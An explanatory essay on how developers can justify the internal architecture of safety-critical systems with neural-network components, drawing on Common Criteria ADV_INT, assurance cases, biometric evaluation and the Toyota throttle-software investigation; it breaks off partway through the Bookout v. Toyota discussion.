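# Justifying the internal architecture of safety-critical systems with learned components

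## What it means to justify internal structure

A safety-critical system, such as a reactor controller, an aircraft's collision-avoidance unit or a car's brakes, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. In some fields, a developer who wants approval for such a system must show that it works and also provide a structural justification. This is an argument that the system deserves trust because its internal structure is modular, simple and understood, along with a description of that structure that others can check.

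Suppose a maritime regulator is examining a driverless ferry. She asks why the developer kept the route-planning software separate from the software that drives the thrusters. The developer answers that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other, and that a small team can review each. The part that finds other boats in the camera images is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules, and it contains several million numbers. When the regulator asks why it has those particular numbers, the developer can explain how training produced them. It is not obvious whether that counts as an answer, or whether a regulator can reasonably insist on a better one.

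### How the structural argument works

The argument is older than the present use of machine learning. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) sets it out at length, starting from the limits of testing. An engineer who loads a steel beam with a few different weights can infer how it will behave under the weights in between, because physical quantities vary smoothly. Ordinary software lacks that continuity, since one changed input can send a program down a different branch, and there are far too many possible inputs and histories to try them all. Tests therefore leave most of the behaviour unexamined, and someone has to reason from the design and the code to show that the software has the property that matters.

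People can only reason like this about things small enough to understand. The developer therefore divides the system into modules, each with a stated purpose and a stated interface to the others. If the modules really are separate, a reviewer can read all of one without keeping the rest in mind, a tester can test it alone against its stated purpose, and a programmer can change it without side effects elsewhere. Faults in such a system are less likely to go unnoticed.

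The committee asked developers for an independence argument, which shows that only certain components can affect a given property. The easiest case is two components on separate processors with no shared memory. The argument fails in the programming language C unless the developer restricts the language, because C lets a program treat an arbitrary integer as a memory address, so any module might overwrite another's data. The committee wrote that "there is no alternative to simplicity". Where independence holds, the developer can confine a critical property to a few small components and prove things about them that nobody could prove about the whole system.

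The same committee argued that no one can establish a system's dependability by checking its modules one at a time. Its example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust until both landing gears were compressed, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, and it overran the runway. One pilot died. The software met its specification. A reviewer who found every module simple and correct would still have missed the fault, which was the designers' assumption about how to tell that the aircraft had landed.

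### Describing, giving reasons, meeting a standard

A demand to "justify the structure" can contain three different duties. The first is to list the modules, their interfaces and their dependences accurately enough for an outsider to check. The second is to explain why the developer divided the system here and not there. The third is to show that the result meets a standard of simplicity, whatever the reasons were. Meeting one duty doesn't ensure meeting the others, since a developer can accurately describe a tangled design, or have good reasons for a design that is still too complex to review. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, makes the demand a standing duty, and it matters there too which of the three an evaluator is enforcing.

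A standard for internal structure can rely largely on two old measures from software design, coupling and cohesion. Coupling is the degree to which modules depend on one another, and cohesion is the degree to which the tasks inside one module belong together. Designers want low coupling and high cohesion. The National Research Council committee considered coupling a good indicator of how much effort a dependability argument will take, since each dependence brings another component into the argument.

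Cyclomatic complexity is a plain count of the independent paths through a piece of code. To find it, draw each statement as a node and each possible step from one statement to the next as an edge. Then

M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of unconnected pieces in the drawing, which is 1 for a single module. Take a program of five lines:

```
1  read distance
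2  if distance < 50:
3      slow down
4  record distance
5  end
```

The nodes are the five lines. The five edges run from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 2 to 4 (when the distance is 50 or more), 3 to 4, and 4 to 5. So M = 5 − 5 + 2 = 2, which matches the two paths, one that slows the ferry and one that does not. Each further "if" adds one to M.

Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST, use the count to set the number of tests a module needs. They also limit the count because complex modules tend to contain more errors. Their preferred policy is to keep every module at 10 or below "or provide a written explanation of why the limit was exceeded". A limit with no exceptions would reject harmless code, such as a module that only chooses among thirty options, which scores high even though a reviewer can read each option in isolation. Loosening the measure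 instead also caused problems. One developer divided the count by the number of options in such a choice, so adding a ten-way choice that did nothing could reduce a module's complexity from 90 to a "modified" 10.

### Assurance cases

A structural justification usually reaches a regulator as part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When that property is safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Structural justification is one kind of argument in such a case. It can be used alongside behavioural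 evidence, which comes from what the system does in tests, simulation or service, whatever its internal structure.

The assurance case itself can be modular. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) report on their work at the assurance company DNV on a real autonomous ferry. They first tried to write one undivided case for safe navigation, but gave up because it needed too many nodes with too many dependencies, and because some of the companies involved did not want to share their details with each other. So they wrote a contract for each component, a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. For instance, the motion planner guarantees a next position that keeps the ferry safe, assuming it receives data on all obstacles, and the situational-awareness component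 guarantees those data.

A contract doesn't specify how a component does its job, so the hypothetical ferry's developer could use a trained network for the situational-awareness component and leave the rest of the structure unchanged. But McGeorge and Glomsrud also require an assessor to consider whether each contract's guarantee could fail even when all its assumptions are true. For a short hand-written module, the assessor can look for such a failure in the code.

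### How a neural network computes, and how training sets its weights

A neural network is a large formula made of small, identical steps. Each step, or unit, takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and another adjustable number together, and passes on the total, often replacing negative totals with zero. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and 0.1 as the added number, a unit computes 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. For an image, the first layer takes the brightness of every pixel, and the last produces a number such as 0.93 for "boat". Engineers choose the network layout, which is the number of layers and how they connect, but they do not choose the weights (a term that here includes the added numbers).

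Training does that using examples with known answers and a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong the network's output is. Suppose the right output above was 1.0 and the loss is the square of the error, so 0.01. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number: 0.6 for the weight 0.5, 0.4 for the weight −0.25, and 0.2 for the 0.1. Training subtracts a small fraction of each rate from the corresponding number. If the fraction is a hundredth, the numbers become 0.494, −0.254 and 0.098, and the unit computes 1.072, which is closer to 1.0. Training adjusts every unit at once in this way for each example, and goes through the whole collection many times.

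No engineer chose the weight 0.494. The only reason anyone can give for it is that it reduced the loss, given the other weights at that point in training, and the same is true of every other weight in the network. Cyclomatic complexity, the usual measure of code complexity, does not capture this problem, because a few loops of multiplication and addition can run a network of a hundred weights or a billion, and the code stays within a limit of 10 in both cases.

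It helps, then, to ask about the parts of such a system one at a time.

| Part | In the supposed ferry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Camera software, route planner, thruster control | Engineers write it |
| Interfaces | Images in; a list of boats with positions out | Engineers specify them |
| Network layout | Number, size and connection of the layers | Engineers choose it, often by trial |
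| Weights | Several million numbers | Training sets them |
| Training data and process | Labelled harbour images, loss function, length of training | Engineers collect and choose them |
| Specification of the task | What counts as a boat, at what range, in what weather | Engineers write some of it; the examples carry the rest |

The weights differ from the other rows because describing them exactly does little to explain the network's behavior. The developer can print every weight, as exact a description as any regulator could ask for, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about why the network mistakes a buoy for a boat.

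### How safety engineers see the difficulty

The most thorough recent account from the engineering side is the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US committee that surveyed the field as it stood at the end of 2024. The committee writes that safety standards demand components that are interpretable, traceable, accurate and robust, and that all four properties are still research topics in machine learning. In its best-known comparison, it put the best image classifier at 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, against a common requirement of one error in a billion for critical systems. The classifier's error rate is about thirty million times the required rate, so a somewhat better classifier would still fall far short.

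The comparison is rough, though, because one figure counts errors per picture, while safety targets often count failures per hour of operation. A failure rate of one in a billion is also hard to justify for conventional software. The National Research Council committee said in 2007 that there was no scientific basis for inferring so low a rate from the fact that a developer had followed the prescribed process.

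A conventional component has a written specification, and a reviewer can compare the code with it. According to the National Academies committee, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar answers. That assumption can fail badly. In one well-known case, a change too small for the eye to notice made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Networks extract useful features from images, but it is hard to tell how a network defines those features or where they stop, and the committee concludes that engineers cannot currently inspect the internals for errors and missing coverage. One network that distinguished bears from dogs had learned to rely on snow in the background, a rule that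 a reviewer could have found and deleted in a hand-written classifier.

### Four answers

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a regulator should require. Their answers fall into four groups, which a single project may combine.

Some would demand structural justification of the whole system, including the learned component. The National Research Council committee's reasoning supports this view. It puts the need for evidence first, so a developer who cannot supply it must cut the system's functions or, ultimately, not build the system. In line with this view, some safety standards explicitly forbid some uses of machine learning. Such a requirement has the advantage of not exempting the component with the hardest job, but it would mean giving up that job. Engineers use learned components largely in settings such as open roads, where a system will meet objects and conditions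 that nobody mapped beforehand.

On another view, developers need to justify only the structure around the learned component. They assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and justify the structure that catches its errors. The National Academies committee suggests fault detectors, or radar and lidar (ranging by laser) for when camera recognition fails. Such a system can be quite modular. The typical self-driving architecture that the committee reproduces has eight separate vision components, which feed separate modules for combining the data, planning and control. The dispute is over how independent the safeguards are. A car restricted to clear daylight needs something to detect fog, and, as the committee points out, a detector that is itself a trained network makes errors of its own.

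A third group would rely on behavioural evidence for the learned component instead of justifying its structure. Developers already do this to some extent, because formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rest on testing. Lee and colleagues say that arguments based on component-level understanding cannot fully apply to large neural networks, whose capabilities developers discover after training. They mainly mean generative and frontier systems, and a small network with one narrow task is an easier case. Supporters can add that a system's behaviour is what injures people, so behaviour is the right thing to gather evidence about. Opponents can cite the 2007 argument about untested inputs. They can also cite a newer argument from the National Academies committee that a test of whether a network notices unfamiliar objects is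 only as good as the tester's sample of those objects, and nobody can check before deployment that the sample resembles what the network will encounter.

The remaining answer is to redesign the learned component so that it has a structure that can be justified. The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a think-tank report of March 2026, attributes the exclusion of machine learning from safety-critical work mainly to poor reliability, poor interpretability and the difficulty of intervening in a system's internals. It proposes that the US National Science Foundation put $80 million to $100 million over five years into an institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned parts with explicit reasoning. The learned parts in such designs are modular and reusable, which would give a reviewer distinct parts to examine. The National Academies committee found the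 approach promising for explanation, but reported that existing models do well mainly in simulated environments and struggle with unfamiliar tasks, arguably because their perception and reasoning parts are only loosely connected.

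## Common Criteria: a standing duty to justify internals

The Common Criteria is an international scheme under which governments recognise one another's security certificates for products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. It covers protection against deliberate attacks, so a certificate is no evidence that a brake controller is safe. It matters for safety-critical systems because of the form of one requirement, under which a developer who wants a high-level certificate has to describe the product's internals, name a standard for judging them, and show that they meet it.

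The structural argument is stronger in security. An attacker may need only an afternoon to find a flaw that would appear by chance once in a billion uses, and can then exploit it every time. Tests on typical inputs are a poor guide to what an attacker will try, so evaluation depends more on people reading the design.

### What ADV_INT requires

The requirement belongs to a family called ADV_INT, "TSF internals". The TSF is the part of a product that enforces its security, plus anything else that could stop the product from meeting its security requirements. On a phone, it would include the code that checks the passcode but not the calculator, as long as the calculator cannot access that code's memory.

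The catalogue of assurance requirements in Common Criteria (2012) gives the reasons for the family. A TSF with well-structured internals is easier to build, less likely to contain flaws that an attacker could use, and easier to maintain without adding new ones. The catalogue does not quantify how much less likely such flaws are. A well-structured TSF is also easier to understand for both the developer and the evaluator, who works for an independent laboratory, and it gives them a basis for designing tests.

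The family has three levels. ADV_INT.1 requires the developer to structure a chosen subset of the TSF well, such as the files that encrypt and decrypt. ADV_INT.2 extends this to the whole TSF. ADV_INT.3 also requires that the whole TSF not be "overly complex". At every level the developer must provide "an internals description and justification". The justification lists the characteristics the developer used to judge that the internals are well-structured and, at the third level, not too complex. The description must show that the TSF has those characteristics. The evaluator confirms that the documents contain what they should, then performs her own internals analysis.

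"Justification" has a narrow meaning in these clauses. A developer can satisfy them by describing the product accurately and justifying a standard that the product meets, without explaining why the product has these modules and not others. The developer must justify the design itself only where it departs from good practice. The drafters accept that a useful product will usually contain some undesirable coupling, some modules with loosely related functions and some complexity, and they allow these for the sake of performance or compatibility if the developer can justify them.

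The drafters thought products varied too widely for the requirement to be more specific than "well-structured" or "minimum complexity", so they left the developer to name a standard suited to the technology.

### Which certificates carry the duty

Products receive certificates at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) lists the requirements for each level. ADV_INT depends on two related families, ADV_TDS and ADV_IMP, which a developer meets first. ADV_TDS covers the written design, and ADV_IMP covers access to the source code or other form from which the developer builds the product.

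| Level | Internal structure (ADV_INT) | Design description (ADV_TDS) | Implementation (ADV_IMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | None | None | None |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | None | Subsystems | None |
| EAL4 | None | Subsystems and modules | All of it open to the evaluator, a sample mapped to the design |
| EAL5 | Whole TSF well-structured | Modules, in semi-formal notation | As at EAL4 |
| EAL6 | Well-structured and not overly complex | Every module in full, semi-formal | All of it mapped to the design |
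| EAL7 | As at EAL6 | As at EAL6, plus a formal specification of the subsystems | As at EAL6 |

ADV_INT.1 appears in none of the seven evaluation assurance levels. It is meant for special circumstances, such as when a buyer is worried about one cryptographic module that is separate from the rest of the product.

A developer can add a requirement to a level, for example by seeking EAL4 with ADV_INT.2, but cannot remove one. If a product has a neural network inside its TSF, the developer therefore cannot claim EAL5 while exempting the network from the internal structure requirement. She can settle for EAL4 or redesign the product so that the network is outside the TSF.

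The duty thus falls mainly on products designed with it in mind. According to Part 5, EAL4 is the highest level to which developers are likely to find it economical to upgrade an existing product line, and an EAL5 product was probably planned for that level from the start. EAL7 is in practice limited to products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. In addition to the structural argument, an EAL5 product must resist penetration tests at the level of an attacker with moderate means, and EAL6 and EAL7 products must resist tests at the level of an attacker with strong means.

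Common Criteria's companion manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has a separate procedure for each of the three levels of ADV_INT. Together, the procedures take up seven of its 471 pages.

Recent revisions have kept the ADV_INT family. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), an overview by a company that evaluates products under the scheme, lists an update to ADV_SPM.1 among the 2022 changes. That component now calls for a formal model of the whole TSF. The fifth edition of the same catalogue, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026. Its foreword lists two main changes, which are revised terminology and a missing step added to the formal-model requirement. The three levels of ADV_INT keep the titles they had in 2012. New terminology can still alter a clause's wording,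 but nothing in the foreword points to a new duty, or to a new exemption for learned components.

### How the annex grades structure

An annex to Common Criteria offers one possible way to judge the structure of ordinary procedural software, which is written as routines that call one another. The annex ranks six kinds of cohesion.

| Cohesion, best first | What the module contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
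| Functional | Activities with a single purpose | A queue manager |
| Sequential | Functions that each feed the next | Writing audit records and keeping a count of violations |
| Communicational | Functions that share outputs | Several kinds of access check |
| Temporal | Tasks that run at about the same time | Start-up or shutdown |
| Logical | Similar operations on different data | The same edit applied to several kinds of record |
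| Coincidental | Tasks with little or no relation | A file of leftover routines |

Coupling has three main grades. The best is call coupling, where modules communicate only through documented function calls. Within this grade, passing single items of data ranks highest, followed by passing structured data, such as a record with several fields, and then passing a value meant to control the other module's logic. The next grade is common coupling, where modules share a data area. The worst is content coupling, where one module refers directly to another's internals or changes its code.

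In general, only one module should control the contents of a global variable, a value that many parts of a program can reach. A second module may share control if the developer gives sufficient justification, but more than two is unacceptable. The evaluator has to identify which modules are responsible for the contents. If one routine does all the writing but only carries out its callers' requests, its callers count as controlling the variable. Any number of modules may read the variable, though the evaluator should question a case where many do.

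The annex defines complexity as a measure of the decision points and logical paths through the code, which is close to what cyclomatic complexity counts. It sets no limit, but a developer could adopt Watson and McCabe's limit of 10. Unused or redundant code also counts against a product, as do circular dependencies between modules, which can cause deadlock or results that vary with timing. The stated aim of these criteria is a TSF that people can understand easily enough to analyse completely.

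The annex covers procedural software only. For anything else, such as hardware or object-oriented code, the developer and evaluator must consult the literature on good practice in that area. The annex doesn't mention neural networks or name any literature on them.

### A face-matching network at EAL5

Suppose a phone maker seeks an EAL5 certificate for a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. A neural network turns a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. Ordinary code then measures the distance between this list and one stored when the owner set up the phone, and unlocks the phone if the distance is below a threshold. An error in the network's output could unlock the phone for a stranger, so the network is part of the TSF, and ADV_INT.2 applies to the whole TSF.

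| Part | In the face matcher | How the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Camera software, comparison, threshold | The annex applies as written |
| Interfaces | Photograph in, 128 numbers out | The developer can document the format, but probably not what each number stands for |
| Network layout | Layers and their connections | The developer can describe it fully, and it scores well |
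| Weights | Several million numbers | The developer can disclose them all, but has no accepted measure of their structure |
| Training data and process | Photographs of faces, loss function | ADV_INT has no clause on them |
| Specification of the task | Unlock for the owner and nobody else | The developer can write the rule, but the examples decide what counts as the same face |

The developer might name cyclomatic complexity as her measure. The code that runs a simple network looks like this:

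```
1  for each layer:
2      for each unit in the layer:
3          total = the unit's added number
4          for each input to the unit:
5              total = total + weight × input
6          if total < 0:
7              total = 0
8          pass on total
9  end
```

The graph has nine nodes and twelve edges: 1→2, 1→9, 2→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→5, 4→6, 5→4, 6→7, 6→8, 7→8 and 8→2. So M = 12 − 9 + 2 = 5, which is one for each of the three loops, one for the comparison, and one more.

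A network with 18 inputs, a layer of ten units and a second layer of ten units has 10 × 19 + 10 × 11 = 300 weights, including biases. The program above runs this network with a complexity of 5. It could run a network with 300 billion weights at the same complexity, because a larger network only makes the loops repeat more times.

The developer could also write the small network without loops, using a separate comparison for each of its twenty units. It would behave identically, and its complexity would be 21. An evaluator learns little about the network from either figure. The twenty comparisons can have as many as 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of results, and the network applies a different formula to its inputs for each. A developer could instead use the number of weights as the measure, which would at least grow with the network. But 300 weights are already hard for a person to interpret,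 and the count is the same for an orderly network and a disorderly one of the same size.

The network also looks good when judged by coupling. If each layer counts as a module, it communicates with the next only by passing a list of numbers, which falls in the best of the three main grades. But if a programmer swaps two units in the first layer, the second layer multiplies two of the numbers by the wrong weights and the output is wrong, even though each unit still computes what it did before and the layer still passes on ten numbers. The order of the numbers is therefore part of the interface. ADV_TDS requires a description of structured data to identify and describe every field, so the developer would have to explain what the third number in the list represents, and for a layer inside a trained network there may be no short answer.

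The whole network would earn the top grade for cohesion, since a functionally cohesive module transforms one type of input into one type of output, and the face matcher does that. The grade would be much harder to defend for the units inside the network, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated features. The rule on global variables causes no difficulty, because many steps of the program read the weights but nothing changes them while the phone is in use.

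EAL6 would also require a layered design, which the annex defines as one that separates levels of abstraction and avoids circular dependence. A simple network has layers and no circular dependence, so it seems to comply, although nobody assigned a level of abstraction to each layer.

So a developer could apply every measure in the annex to the face matcher and report good results. An evaluator who thought this absurd could cite the clause allowing departures from good structure, which adds that "the overall objective of achieving understandability must be achieved". Performance may be a good reason for using a network, but it doesn't remove that objective. The outcome depends on whether the evaluator treats the measures as the requirement or as evidence of understanding. The second reading fits the text better, and on that reading the surrounding code could pass while the weights would not.

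### Rebuilding a module from its description

The face matcher would meet a related difficulty at EAL4, before ADV_INT applies. From that level on, the developer must describe the TSF module by module. A description is detailed enough if someone could build the module from it without making further design decisions. The resulting module should have the same interfaces as the original, use other modules' interfaces in the same way, and serve the purpose stated in the description.

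A description might give the network's purpose, its layout, and the form of its input and output. A second team could build a face matcher from that, but they would have to collect photographs and train it themselves, so they would end up with different weights. If each network judges 99 percent of pairs of photographs correctly, and they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on 2 percent, which is 20,000 decisions in a million attempts to unlock a phone.

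The drafters give an example that rules out accepting a purpose and a layout as a design description. A lenient evaluator might accept them, since the test compares the rebuilt module with its stated purpose, and both networks have the purpose of recognising the owner. But the drafters reject even the detailed published standard for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, because it does not fix one particular implementation, and a purpose and a layout fix much less.

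The Common Criteria does not accept source code as a module description. It calls comments useless if they only restate what each line does, because they don't explain what the module is meant to accomplish. If the developer put the weights into the description, the second team could rebuild the network exactly, with no decisions left to make, but the weights would explain less than source code with poor comments.

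A third possibility is to describe the training photographs, the loss function, the order of the examples, and the random numbers from which training started. With enough care, a second team might reproduce the weights from this description, but it would explain how the network was produced, while the drafters ask how the module uses its inputs to perform its function. For hand-written code, the two explanations usually go together because the programmer had to work out the method before writing it down, but a network can be trained without anyone working out its method.

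The requirement to hand over the implementation is easier to meet. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) reproduces the scheme's definition of an "implementation representation": the least abstract representation of the TSF, from which the developer creates the TSF itself without further design refinement. The weights and the code that runs them fit this definition well, but the reasoning behind the requirement applies poorly to weights. Common Criteria lets the evaluator examine a sample, on the view that targeted sampling gives about as much assurance as reading everything. An evaluator can find a mistake by reading a page of code from an access check, but is very unlikely to find one by reading a page of weights.

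The drafters also foresaw developers who submit "shrouded" code, which a program has scrambled to make it hard to read. These developers must explain the scrambling so that the evaluator can obtain the readable original. Trained weights are about as hard to read as shrouded code, but they have no readable original. The closest equivalents are the training data and training program, and an evaluator might reasonably ask for these by treating training as a development tool, like a compiler. Under the definition in the errata, though, a developer could answer that she has already supplied everything from which she builds the phone.

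### How evaluators test biometric verification

The scheme already covers biometric verification, which checks a person's identity from a face, fingerprint or similar trait. Developers often build this component by training. Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022) sets the rules for verification in devices that unlock this way. It is mandatory for every product whose maker claims to conform to the biometric module. Developers, government agencies, test laboratories and academics wrote it together.

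The document divides the evaluation into activities, each with an objective, a list of what the developer must supply, an assessment strategy, and pass or fail criteria. For the security functions, the evaluator tests the product, checks that the guidance for users and administrators is adequate, and checks that the developer's summary describes the design in sufficient detail. Only this last check concerns the product's internals.

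Far more of the document deals with measurement. The developer must write a performance report covering the conditions that influence the results, the selection and instruction of the test subjects, and the test procedure. One chapter covers how many subjects and samples the tests need. Others cover sample quality, how to rate an attacker's effort, and optional tests with artefacts such as an artificial fingerprint. The quantities to measure include the false accept rate (the share of impostors that the device lets in) and the false reject rate (the share of the owner's attempts that it refuses).

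The activities draw on a light set of general requirements, which cover the interfaces, user guidance, product labelling, independent testing and a survey of known vulnerabilities, all at the level that Part 5 assigns to EAL1. They do not include ADV_INT, so an evaluator can pass a face matcher without asking whether its internals are well-structured, and the developer does not have to invent a measure for the weights. In practice, the scheme relies mostly on behavioural evidence for the learned part of the product.

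This works because testers can measure a phone's error rate. If the maker claims that the phone accepts fewer than one stranger in 10,000, and it accepts none in 30,000 independent comparisons between different people, the claim is reasonable, since a phone with a true rate of one in 10,000 would do so well only about 5 percent of the time. Testers can get enough comparisons from 246 people by comparing every subject with every other, which the document calls cross-comparison and which gives 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 pairs. The pairs are not fully independent, because one person with a common sort of face appears in 245 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent comparisons would provide.

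By the same calculation, a safety claim of one failure in a billion would need about three billion comparisons without a failure. A low failure rate among strangers also would not show how the phone responds to an attacker who chooses the input, such as the owner's twin or somebody with a mask. The artefact tests address part of this, but they cover only the kinds of artefact the testers thought of and made.

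### Conformity and confidence

The National Research Council committee's objection to inferring very low failure rates from a prescribed process applies to ADV_INT too. A conforming product's internals meet a standard that its own developer named, and the scheme includes no estimate of how many flaws this prevents. Part 5 describes the assurance levels as a scale that balances the assurance obtained against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. A buyer who learns that a product reached EAL5 knows which examinations it passed, but still needs a separate reason to believe that those examinations make a successful attack unlikely.

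Under the biometric document, a product that passes every listed activity is expected to receive a pass verdict. An evaluator who wants to fail it anyway must justify why the activities were not sufficient for that product. The problem is that this rule shifts the burden to the evaluator once the activities are complete, whereas in an assurance case the developer has to argue that the evidence supports the claim.

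The scheme has a reasonable defence on both counts. The biometric activities are meant to produce comparable and repeatable results across laboratories, which evaluators with wide discretion would not achieve. ADV_INT accepts less comparable results in exchange for room for judgement, because a measure that suits procedural code may be meaningless for a circuit, and a fixed rule would either exclude new technologies or apply the wrong test to them. It also requires the evaluator to do her own analysis, so the developer's choice of measure does not decide the result by itself.

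That defence seems sound for hardware and object-oriented code, because both have established design practice that an evaluator can check the developer's choice against. Trained weights are a harder case. The National Academies committee concluded that engineers cannot currently inspect a network's internals for errors, so an evaluator has no established practice to consult, and a developer who is free to choose the yardstick can pick one that measures only the code around the weights. If the evaluator refuses such a yardstick, the phone maker can still keep the network and have ordinary code require a passcode before the phone opens anything valuable. If that code is independent of the network, the network falls outside the part of the product that protects those valuables, and the evaluator can apply the annex to the passcode check as it stands.

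## Toyota's throttle software: does poor structure show that a system is unsafe?

The face matcher could do well on every measure in the Common Criteria annex even if its weights were opaque. Those measures are also open to doubt for ordinary code, even though an evaluator can apply them to the whole program. The best-documented dispute about them concerns Toyota's throttle software, which contained no learned component.

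From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve, which controls engine power by letting in air. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and software controlled how far a motor opened the valve. Some owners reported that their cars had sped up on their own, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked the space agency NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. Of the six parts listed earlier, this system has only surrounding code, interfaces and a specification. One piece of the software "learns" where the pedal rests, but only by storing a sensor reading.

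### What NASA examined

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) starts from the 426,911 complaints of all kinds that NHTSA received from 2000 to 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of these as unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them in Toyotas. Reports did not rise across Toyota's range when the company introduced electronic throttles, but they did rise after publicity. In a typical complaint, the acceleration lasted from seconds to minutes, left no error code and never happened again. The engineers could not find a car that would repeat a large throttle opening.

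They therefore worked from the design, focusing on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry. Between April and August 2010, a software team working on Toyota's premises examined more than 280,000 lines of code. The team ran three static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, and a model checker, which explores every possible execution of a simplified model. They also simulated the throttle functions and calculated how long tasks could take.

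A software error could explain the complaints only if it had a cause, persisted even though the program refreshes most sensor and control values at least every 16 milliseconds, opened the throttle, and triggered neither an error code nor a fail-safe. The team found no path through the code that met all four conditions.

The hardware tests came closer to finding a cause. In one pedal from a car named in a complaint, a hair-thin growth of metal called a tin whisker had short-circuited the two sensor outputs. This fault could make the throttle jump, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle again. Radio interference well above certification levels did not open the throttle on any of the six cars tested.

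The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings owners described. They added that no reasonable amount of testing can prove such a system free of errors, so the absence of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". The US Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that qualification. In slides about the case, Koopman (2014) quotes him as saying that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

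### The structure NASA found

The software appendix to the report describes code that most reviewers would criticise. The program's tasks each run on their own schedule and share one large memory space without restriction. NASA counted 9,273 global variables with one tool and 11,528 in another count. Every task could reach 82 percent of the data objects. Much of this access was unnecessary, since an analyser flagged 6,971 variables that could have had local scope.

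Shared variables are dangerous because tasks interrupt one another. Suppose a slow task reads a throttle angle of 20 degrees and begins to add 1. An urgent task interrupts it and sets the angle to 0. The slow task then resumes and writes 21, overwriting the urgent command. Programmers prevent this with an interrupt mask, which briefly blocks interruptions. Toyota's code used masks in 865 places, but the team also found tasks of different priority that shared a variable without a mask.

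The number of global variables overstates this particular danger, because a variable that every task can reach may be used by only one. The appendix lists 1,479 variables used by two or more tasks. Fourteen tasks both read and updated the same one. The Common Criteria annex allows at most two modules to control a global variable.

The team estimated that checking every shared variable by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks, while their whole software study took about four months. Toyota said it had already done the check. The team inspected a small random sample and found no discrepancies.

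Toyota's program could look tangled or well managed, depending on what the reviewer counted. It did better when judged by warnings from the analyser Coverity, which gave 1.41 per thousand lines of code, or 0.74 if the line count includes comments and blank lines. The team regarded a rate near or below one as a sign of a well-managed development process.

NASA's team needed special inspection tools and manual reading to examine the code, partly because Toyota used its own coding standard. The team did not consider this a design vulnerability.

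### Bookout v. Toyota

The crash behind the lawsuit happened in 2007. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), a 76-year-old woman driving a 2005 Camry left an Oklahoma freeway, sped down an off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger died. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded systems, which are computers built into other products. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, describes about 18 months of work on Toyota's source code with a team that included three other engineers from his firm. His measurements relate to NASA's as follows, where MISRA C is a set of coding guidelines for the car industry.

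| Measure | Result | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Global variables | 9,273 or 11,528, depending on the count | NASA |
| Functions longer than 75 lines | 200, the longest with 740 lines | NASA |
| Functions with cyclomatic complexity above 50 | 67 | Barr |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the throttle-angle function | Over 100 | Barr |
| Breaches of 35 MISRA C rules | Over 7,000 | NASA |
| Breaches of the full MISRA C set | Over 80,000 | Barr |

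Barr said that a function with a score above 50 is untestable, and he called the throttle-angle function unmaintainable. Watson and McCabe's preferred limit is 10. But a high score does not explain how a car could accelerate by itself, and Barr relied on more specific facts about the design to explain that.

The main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, called Task X at the trial because its real name was confidential, calculated how far the throttle should open. A separate task moved the throttle motor to the angle stored in memory. The operating system kept a record of which tasks to run, and one flipped bit in that record could stop a task. If Task X stopped, the pedal would have no effect, and the motor task would keep the throttle at the last commanded angle. All five fail-safe modes that NASA had identified also ran inside Task X, so they would stop with it.

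Barr identified several ways in which a bit might flip. The main processor's memory had no hardware error correction, although NASA had believed it did. Toyota kept second copies of many variables so that the software could detect corruption, but not of the throttle command or the operating system's record. Software could also corrupt memory. The stack, where running functions keep temporary data, held 4,096 bytes and could overwrite other data if it overflowed. Toyota had told NASA that the program used 41 percent of the stack, but Barr put the figure at 94 percent. The program also contained recursion, in which a function calls itself and uses more of the stack each time.

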